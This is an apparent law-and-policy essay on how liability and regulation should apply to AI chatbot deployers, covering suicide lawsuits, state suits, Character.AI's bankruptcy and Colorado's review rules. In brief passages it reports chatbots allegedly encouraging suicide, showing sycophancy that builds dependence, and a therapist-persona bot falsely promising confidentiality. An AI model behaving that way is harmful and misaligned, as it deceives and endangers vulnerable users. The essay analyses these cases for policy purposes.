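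Negligence and strict-liability claims often involve the same weighing of risk against burden, but the rules of proof differ. Under a 1978 ruling of California's Supreme Court, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove the manufacturer was at fault. In most negligence cases, juries also cannot treat a safeguard that the firm added later as proof of earlier carelessness, but California allows such evidence in strict-liability cases. This could matter in *Raine*, because OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the family sued.

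The best argument for calling a chatbot a product is that a firm designs it once and supplies it to millions of people, who can't inspect it. The argument against is that much of the harm comes from words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, though it accepted that a faulty aeronautical chart might be, since a pilot uses it like a compass. A medication schedule that a chatbot writes for one patient seems closer to the chart, because she is likely to follow it directly.

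The EU has settled much of this by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, first sold after 9 December 2026, and treats medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the needs of the group its maker intends it for. A companion app aimed at lonely people could therefore be defective even if the same design would be acceptable in a tool for programmers.

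American defendants can also invoke the First Amendment. Judge Conway declined at that early stage to treat chatbot output as protected speech, but she let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive speech. Her distinction between design and ideas lets a court examine age checks, session limits and crisis alerts without judging any particular sentence the chatbot wrote. The distinction is harder to apply to sycophancy, because the alleged defect is a tendency to agree with users that shows only in what the chatbot writes.

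### Suicide, and what users do themselves

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, with two main exceptions. A defendant can be liable if their wrongdoing caused a mental state in which the person couldn't resist the impulse to die by suicide, or if they had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does for its patients. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court refused to extend that duty to pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man, partly because the duty might discourage people from offering help.

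A chatbot company can make a similar argument, since a firm that fears liability may end every conversation about sadness. The comparison is weaker where the chatbot allegedly encouraged the suicide or the company profits from long conversations. The death is also harder to dismiss as unforeseeable when the user's distress was known. If he said repeatedly that he planned to kill himself, a safeguard should have addressed that danger.

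A deployer can therefore be worse off for knowing about a risk if it responds badly. If the companion app's software in Deployment B flagged a user 377 times and nobody read the flags, the deployer would be in a worse position in court than if it had never looked for signs of harm. Lange's duty to look for harm would remove part of the incentive not to look.

The user's own fault usually reduces the damages without ending the case. If a jury values a loss at $5 million and assigns the user 20% of the fault, the firm pays $4 million. Courts judge a child by the care expected of a child of the same age and experience, so breaking the terms of use should count less against a 16-year-old than against an adult.

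Claims involve a further step when the person harmed was not the user. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A ruling that it had such a duty would give companies a strong reason to read private conversations.

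Causation is hardest to prove when the harm is common. In the earlier example, the companion app caused 2,000 of its users' 42,000 cases of serious depression. The chance that it caused any particular case is about 5%, but a plaintiff normally has to show that the app more likely than not caused the harm. On statistics alone, all 42,000 would lose, and the firm would pay nothing for 2,000 injuries. If the app pushed the rate from 2% to just above 4%, more than 80,000 people could win, although nearly half of them would have been depressed anyway. Lawsuits work better when a transcript links what the chatbot said to what a particular person did next.

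### State attorneys general and a bankruptcy

A state that sues for deception doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a death. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and failure to discourage suicide, and treat sycophancy as a way of building dependence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

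Deception claims are a weak source of safety standards because they depend on what a firm has promised. A deployer can reduce its exposure by advertising less, without changing the product. California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, goes beyond the firm's promises. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also alleges a public nuisance, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). That theory concerns danger to the public at large. However, the suit is about cybersecurity incidents, so it may settle little about companion apps.

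Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle *Garcia*. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits, though states can usually keep enforcing their safety and consumer laws. Plaintiffs without a completed settlement must then compete with other creditors for the firm's remaining assets, much as one would expect from Shavell's work on judgment-proof firms.

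Character.AI's remaining assets include its users' conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that an auction planned for 1 December included the chats of 2.1 million minors, and that the only disclosed bidder had existed for one day when the company chose it. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). A Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had promised consumer groups testing it that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). A deployer that stores such conversations should plan for its own failure, for instance by committing in advance to delete them if it closes.

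### Dividing liability between provider and deployer

OpenAI both builds and deploys ChatGPT, so the suits against it seldom raise the question of who should pay when a small firm deploys a model rented from a supplier. *Moffatt* suggests that the deployer is liable to its own customers for what its chatbot tells them. *Garcia* and *Mobley* suggest that the supplier might be liable too. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway refused to dismiss Google partly because the plaintiff alleged that it had helped integrate its models into the Character.AI app, which could make it liable as a component manufacturer. In *Mobley*, Workday could be liable because its customers allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it.

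Colorado's SB 26-189 uses comparative fault for discrimination claims over automated decisions, and holds developers liable only for uses they intended, marketed or contracted for. The statute's other duties help show who was at fault. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that developers must give deployers documentation of intended uses and known limitations, and tell them about material changes. Developers and deployers must both keep compliance records for at least three years. A landlord who ignored a documented warning will probably bear a larger share of the liability than one who never received it.

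Suppose a rejected tenant wins $100,000, and the court assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the landlord.

| | Joint and several liability | Colorado's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | Tenant receives $100,000 | Tenant receives $100,000 |
| Developer is bankrupt | Tenant receives $100,000, all from the landlord | Tenant receives $30,000 |
| Landlord used the tool for a purpose the developer never intended, marketed or agreed to | Both may be liable | Developer owes nothing |

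Colorado's rule is fairer to a small deployer, which doesn't have to pay for a model it couldn't repair. But the victim then bears the risk that the developer is insolvent, although she chose neither company. The deployer chose its supplier and can ask whether that supplier is insured, so there is a good case for making the deployer cover at least part of a bankrupt developer's share. Limiting the developer's liability to intended uses also gives developers a reason to define those uses narrowly in their contracts. A model provider could forbid companionship in its contract while still collecting fees from companion apps. A court would then have to decide whether knowingly accepting that business for years amounted to agreeing to the use.

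### Fixing the standard by statute

Legislators have proposed several ways to replace case-by-case judgment. One is a safe harbour, which protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. An early version of California's SB 813, which did not become law in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence in personal-injury suits. Supporters argue that firms would know in advance what to do, and that specialist certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature. The main objection is that certifiers who compete for developers' fees have a reason to be lenient. A victim might then get no compensation because a certifier missed the fault. A model's certificate is also weak evidence that an app built on it is safe, if the app gives the model new instructions and is used by teenagers.

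The federal RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would give AI developers a safe harbour from many claims if they publish their system's design specifications and known limits. The protection would apply when a professional, such as a doctor, uses the system for a client. This would leave more of the responsibility with Deployment C, the hospital group, which has trained staff but can't examine the model itself.

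Strict liability would move the burden towards firms. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Deployers who substantially modify a system would be liable like developers. Full strict liability would go further by removing the need to prove a defect. Its main advantage is that firms would have a reason to limit risky use, because they would pay even for harm that reasonable precautions don't prevent. Under negligence, a firm that runs a companion app with reasonable care pays nothing if a user is harmed by a tenth hour of conversation in one day. But strict liability also makes deployers pay for losses they can't prevent, which may drive out useful services, and plaintiffs must still prove causation. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*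 reports another House draft that would make it easier to sue developers.

The proposal with the most powerful sponsors is narrower than these. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a federal duty of care. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. Negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they had taken reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

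The draft would also prevent states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as help with designing nuclear or biological weapons. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes this as overriding state AI laws, but Rozen's sources spoke only of certain risks. On the narrower reading, state laws on companion chatbots and hiring tools would remain enforceable. The draft's wording could also affect lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a federal statute barring states from imposing different "requirements" on medical devices also barred many injury claims, because a finding of negligence imposes a requirement too.

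Supporters can argue that one national rule, enforced by officials who can test dangerous models, is better than 50 states regulating the same laboratory. Opponents can reply that Congress would be replacing the rules of states that have already acted with an untested standard. Neither argument has much to do with ordinary deployers, because the duty would fall on the companies that build frontier models and would not cover a suicide or a biased rejection.

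*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had reached a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election. Democrats won both chambers in that election, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that the shape of Congress's work on AI was still unclear. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

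## Combining risk, users and firm size in one rule

Legislators have mostly dealt with risk, user vulnerability and firm size one at a time. The AI Act classifies uses by risk, the chatbot laws classify users by age, and exemptions classify firms by headcount or revenue. A combined rule must handle cases where the three conflict, as they do for the companion app in Deployment B.

### Multiply, take the highest, or add to a floor

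The simplest method is to score each factor and multiply the scores. Here are the results for the three deployments, using invented scores from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| | Danger of the use | User vulnerability | Firm size | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: returns assistant, 60 staff | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B: companion app, 12 staff | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| C: triage assistant, large hospital group | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

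Multiplying danger by vulnerability makes sense, because expected harm is also calculated by multiplying. A flaw does more damage among users who are fifty times as likely to be hurt, like the vulnerable 2% in the earlier mixed-population example. But firm size isn't part of expected harm. If the companion app's owner grew from 12 staff to 1,200, the app's score would triple, although its users would be in no more danger.

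The result also depends on how the legislator numbers the scale. If the scores run from 0 to 2 instead of 1 to 3, the hospital group scores 8, but the companion app scores 2 × 2 × 0 = 0, the same as the returns assistant. The app would no longer be regulated, even though nothing about the deployments has changed.

A second method bases a deployer's obligations on its highest-scoring factor. Firm size has to be left out, or a multinational using an AI assistant for returns would have the same obligations as a hospital using AI for triage. On danger and vulnerability alone, A scores 1 and both B and C score 3, so the app's owner can't offset the danger by employing few people. But B and C then need identical safeguards, although their users face different dangers. The method also ignores combinations of factors. A moderately dangerous product for moderately vulnerable users gets the same score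 as an equally dangerous product for less vulnerable users, even though its expected harm is higher.

The third method sets minimum duties for every deployer and adds specific duties for each factor present. The minimum might include logs, tests with ordinary questions, a notice that AI is in use, and a named person who reads alerts and complaints. A chatbot open to the public would also refer users in crisis to a helpline. A deployer would have further duties if a mistake could cause serious injury, if children or people in distress were likely to use the product, or if it reached very many people.

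This comparison assumes that the first two methods assign each deployment one of three packages of safeguards. The basic package is the floor, the middle one adds a risk assessment and monitoring, and the full one contains everything in the table. A product of 6 or a highest factor of 2 leads to the middle package, and a product of 18 or a highest factor of 3 leads to the full one. Each cell lists the methods that would require the safeguard.

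| Safeguard | A: returns assistant | B: companion app | C: triage assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor | All three | All three | All three |
| Written risk assessment; monitoring for patterns of harm | None | All three | All three |
| Trained staff who act on urgent cases | None | Highest factor; floor with additions | All three |
| Independent audit | None | Highest factor; floor with additions | All three |
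| Age checks and protective settings for children | None | Highest factor; floor with additions | Multiplication; highest factor |
| Clinical testing before release | None | Highest factor | All three |

The methods give the same result for the shop. If the floor takes two days to set up and an hour a week to maintain, it costs the shop about $2,700 in the first year at $40 an hour.

The rules' results differ most for the companion app. Under multiplication, the app would need no crisis staff, audit or age checks because its company has only 12 employees. Under the highest-factor rule, it would need all three, but also clinical testing designed for hospitals. That rule would also require the hospital group to check the ages of patients whose birth dates are in its records. Only the floor with additions gives each deployment obligations that fit its dangers.

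That fit takes legislators more work, since they have to write each addition and define what triggers it. They may also miss combinations. A medical chatbot for teenagers, for example, might need safeguards that neither the medical list nor the children's list contains.

Under the third method, firm size can still affect how a deployer meets its duties. The companion app's owner could use shared audits, shorter forms and later audit dates, but it would still need enough staff to review crisis messages. If it couldn't afford them, it could stop admitting new users until it had the money, or try to justify having too few reviewers under the Sedona Conference's test.

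The firm might object that this is too much for 12 people. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar objection from providers of large models, who must test them under EU law. The paper would weigh the burden of a test against the provider's size and capacity, but also consider how far the provider's constraints are "self-inflicted". A firm that chose to take on 2 million users without hiring anybody to look after them caused much of the difficulty itself.

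### Fixed rules and open standards

Legislators also have to decide how precisely to write each duty. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law-and-economics scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when the law's requirements are decided. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, lawmakers decide what the law requires before people act, while with a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards.

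A rule costs more to write than a standard, because somebody must first study the problem, but less to use. Under a standard, each person who wants to comply has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to work out the answer. Kaplow concluded that rules are better for situations that occur often, since the cost of writing them is spread over many cases.

Suppose a detailed rule on crisis messages costs $2 million to prepare and a general standard costs $200,000. If each deployer pays $1,000 to learn the rule but would pay $6,000 for advice on the standard, the rule is cheaper overall once more than 360 deployers need to learn what is required of them. If new models make the rule obsolete every two years, more than 360 deployers must use it in each two-year period for it to remain cheaper.

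Thousands of firms run chatbots that distressed people may write to, so a fixed rule about helpline referrals is easy to justify. A fixed time limit for reading alerts also makes sense for companion apps. Far fewer hospitals use triage assistants, and their wards and staffing differ, so a standard is a better way to govern how closely nurses check each suggestion. AI flattery is common enough to justify a rule, but nobody yet knows how to write a good one.

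Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from how complicated the law should be, since a rule can list ten conditions and a standard can leave out relevant facts. The floor with additions could therefore use rules, standards or both. Its triggers are better written as rules, because a firm needs to know which duties apply before it can look them up.

### Colorado's draft standard for human review

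Colorado has tried to write a standard that accounts for both the harm and the size of the firm. Its law on automated decisions requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". On 11 August 2026, the Colorado Attorney General's office filed draft rules to clarify the law, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, as drafted in August, list seven factors that determine whether a review is commercially reasonable:

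- the type of review the case requires
- the magnitude of the harm from the decision
- whether the harm is reversible
- the value of examining the available evidence
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

No single factor decides the matter, and the deployer has to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. Colorado's statute has no size threshold and covers nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, so a small deployer has to argue its case under the seven factors. California's rules on automated decisions, by contrast, exempt a business that earns less than about $28 million a year, handles the data of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households, and gets no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing data.

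When the decision is "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft shifts the balance by presuming that a review is reasonable. The deployer can rebut this only by showing that the review is technically or financially impossible, or that it couldn't change the result. This test is even stricter than the gross-disproportion test in *Edwards*. A small landlord could hardly ever meet it, because reading one tenant's file is rarely impossible.

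Three examples in the draft illustrate how much review a case might need.

| Decision | What went wrong | Review |
|---|---|---|
| A property manager doesn't renew a low-income tenant's lease | The software counted rule violations of which the tenant had been cleared | A person considers the tenant's evidence |
| The same decision | The data are correct and the tenant has always paid on time | A person audits the software and, if it can't be corrected, decides from the evidence alone |
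| A shop refuses a customer its credit card at the checkout | Nothing, since the customer's credit score was below the limit | A person confirms that the software worked |

The graded reviews are sensible because they reserve the most expensive work for cases where a tenant might lose a home. But in its examples, the draft counts every loss of housing as a denial of a basic need, whether or not the loss can be reversed. A tenant who finds a similar flat next door suffers much less than one who becomes homeless. The draft also requires deployers to suspend the decision during the review where possible, which would make fewer losses irreversible.

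In ordinary cases the standard works a little like multiplication, since a firm's small size can offset a modest harm, but in the gravest cases what a firm must do depends almost entirely on the harm. The draft also sets fixed rules for every firm, such as confirming a request within 10 days and completing the review within 45. The wording of other duties gives small firms some relief. For example, the reviewer must be independent of the person who made the original decision, but only "whenever feasible".

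Size plays a narrower role in the draft's chatbot rules. The department would consider an operator's size and money when judging whether its method of estimating age is commercially reasonable. Size isn't one of the factors for judging whether the operator took "technically feasible" measures to keep sexual content from minors, and those factors include the option of not deploying the chatbot at all. The companion app's owner could therefore cite its small budget to justify a cheaper age check, but the draft has no similar allowance for its measures against sexual content. The returns assistant would probably escape the chatbot rules, because the draft counts a status update about a purchase as a narrow task.

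Business and consumer groups wanted opposite changes to the draft. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations pressed for stronger rules. Crenshaw, commenting on the revised version of 6 October, complained that its rule on human review demanded more than the statute. He also asked for at least twelve months to comply and pointed out that the department had published no estimate of the rules' cost. The missing estimate matters because a standard that weighs cost against harm gives little guidance when nobody knows what a typical review costs.

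The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, reported on 3 December that they were not yet final. A court order in x.AI's lawsuit has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The adopted version keeps the August draft's 10-day and 45-day limits and still bars AI from assisting in the review. The seven factors above come from that draft, and their wording may have changed.

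### When deployers classify themselves

A combined rule fails if firms can quietly decide that it doesn't apply to them. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and post a summary online. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly: a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence.

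For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices the law requires for applicants.

The 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may have used no hiring software, and others may have decided that their recruiters had the final say. The compliance rate would be 100% if only 18 of the employers used covered tools, and about 9% if half did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt from the law or ignoring it.

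Employers also have good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. An audit costs money, and a bad result gives a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit, while the fine is at most $1,500 per violation. The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

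One remedy is to require firms that consider themselves exempt to file a short statement of their reasons, much as the EU requires of providers that consider their systems low-risk. Inspectors would then have a list of these firms to check. Filing a false statement would also be a violation itself, and it would be easier to prove than a mistaken judgement about a recruiter's discretion.

Under Colorado's adopted rules, as Staney describes them, the state instead presumes that a tool's score for a candidate influenced the decision if somebody at the firm saw the score before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding analysed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. Evidence that the employer has decided against the tool also helps.

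Crenshaw objected that the October version "penalizes accuracy". Its presumption depended partly on whether the score matched the outcome, so a careful reviewer who independently agreed with an accurate tool would trigger it. The adopted presumption seems to depend on whether somebody saw the score, which meets part of this objection but applies to more employers. It may also give recruiters a reason to overrule the tool occasionally, just for the record. Even so, it corrects the main fault of New York's law, because an employer that keeps no evidence is covered instead of exempt.

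Legislators who adopt the floor with additions can reduce the problem by choosing triggers that outsiders can observe. Anybody can find out roughly how many people have downloaded the companion app, whether its characters remember earlier conversations and whether its advertisements appeal to teenagers. If the extra duties depended on whether its users were "vulnerable", the owner could describe the app as entertainment and owe only the minimum duties.

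### Changing the duties as evidence arrives

Any classification made before release is partly a guess, so a good rule should specify what evidence would change the classification. Utah is trying this in a state-approved pilot, in which an AI system from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments on 5 October (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

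This staged schedule suits a low-risk product. After the hundredth patient, a mistake may reach someone before a doctor sees it, but the wrong acne cream usually does little lasting damage. The same schedule would be reckless for a product whose errors can kill, because 500 cases are too few to reliably reveal rare errors. The 3/n rule from drug trials gives the number of error-free cases a regulator would need to be confident that the error rate is below a given limit.

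| Rate of serious error to rule out | Cases needed without one |
|---|---|
| 3% | 100 |
| 0.6% | 500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

If the hospital group in Deployment C assesses 300 patients a day, it would reach 30,000 in 100 days. For these cases to be useful evidence, nurses would have to judge a sample of patients before seeing the assistant's suggestion, because they might otherwise just agree with it. A shop that uses software to rank 30 job applicants a year would need a thousand years to reach 30,000 cases. Small deployers therefore have to pool their results or rely on the provider's, and should keep the stricter checks until such evidence exists.

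Sampling also finds problems slowly. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and a doctor checks 20. The chance that a week's sample contains an error is 18%, so on average the doctor would find the first one after five or six weeks, when the system had written about 55 wrong prescriptions. That delay is probably tolerable for acne. For a more dangerous drug, the doctor would need a larger sample or one that concentrated on unusual patients.

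A deployer's schedule for loosening supervision should depend on more than a count of patients. It should also specify how many errors return the deployer to an earlier stage, and it should restart when the provider replaces the model, because the earlier cases tested a different system.

Testing can be staged as well. Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests of large models and requiring more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying, until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. They also apply EU law's three conditions for a proportionate measure to these tests. A test is suitable if it gives the regulator meaningful information about the risk, necessary if no cheaper test is at least as informative, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh what it reveals.

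Their example is a model that might help criminals find unknown flaws in software. The first test gives the model strong hints about where the flaw is. A model that fails even with these hints is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so the regulator can stop testing it. If the model passes, it moves on to a more realistic test, which costs more to set up and run.

Tests of a deployer's safeguards work the opposite way. If the companion app misses many of 200 plainly worded messages about suicide in a cheap test, its detector doesn't work, and the firm needs to repair it before paying for further tests. Passing proves little, since real users are often indirect, so the next step might be simulated conversations that last for weeks, and then a study with volunteers. The approach suits small firms because it postpones the largest costs until the results of cheaper tests justify them. But Mougan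 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for measuring how informative a test is or weighing that against its burden.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public agencies set such triggers in advance. An agency would classify each use by the type of risk, the sector and whether errors are reversible. Stricter controls, including suspension, would then start automatically if certain incidents occurred or certain new abilities appeared. Xavier hasn't tested the proposal. Its main attraction is that officials would decide what counts as a warning before they have a popular product to defend.

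The companion app, for example, might have to stop admitting new users if staff read fewer than 95% of urgent alerts within an hour. A regulator would need reliable figures to enforce this. Under Colorado's August draft, chatbot operators would report each year how many users they referred to crisis services, how many conversations took place and what share of the referrals were justified. They would also state which of five size classes they belong to, based on monthly users. The companion app would fall in the middle one, but the draft attaches no extra duties to any size class.

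The share of justified referrals could mislead a regulator who relied on it alone. Suppose 1,000 users are in crisis and the app refers 100 people, 95 of whom are in crisis. The firm can report that 95% of referrals were justified, although the app missed 905 people in crisis. Under the draft, operators would describe how they find such failures but could choose the measure. A trigger should use the share of crises that the app recognises, which the firm could estimate by having trained staff read a random sample of conversations from volunteers.

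The deployer will usually hold most of this evidence and may avoid collecting any that could bring stricter duties. The rule can reverse that incentive by starting with the stricter duties and relaxing them only when the firm shows that its product is safe. A firm that never studies its users would then have to keep its full crisis staff and yearly audits.
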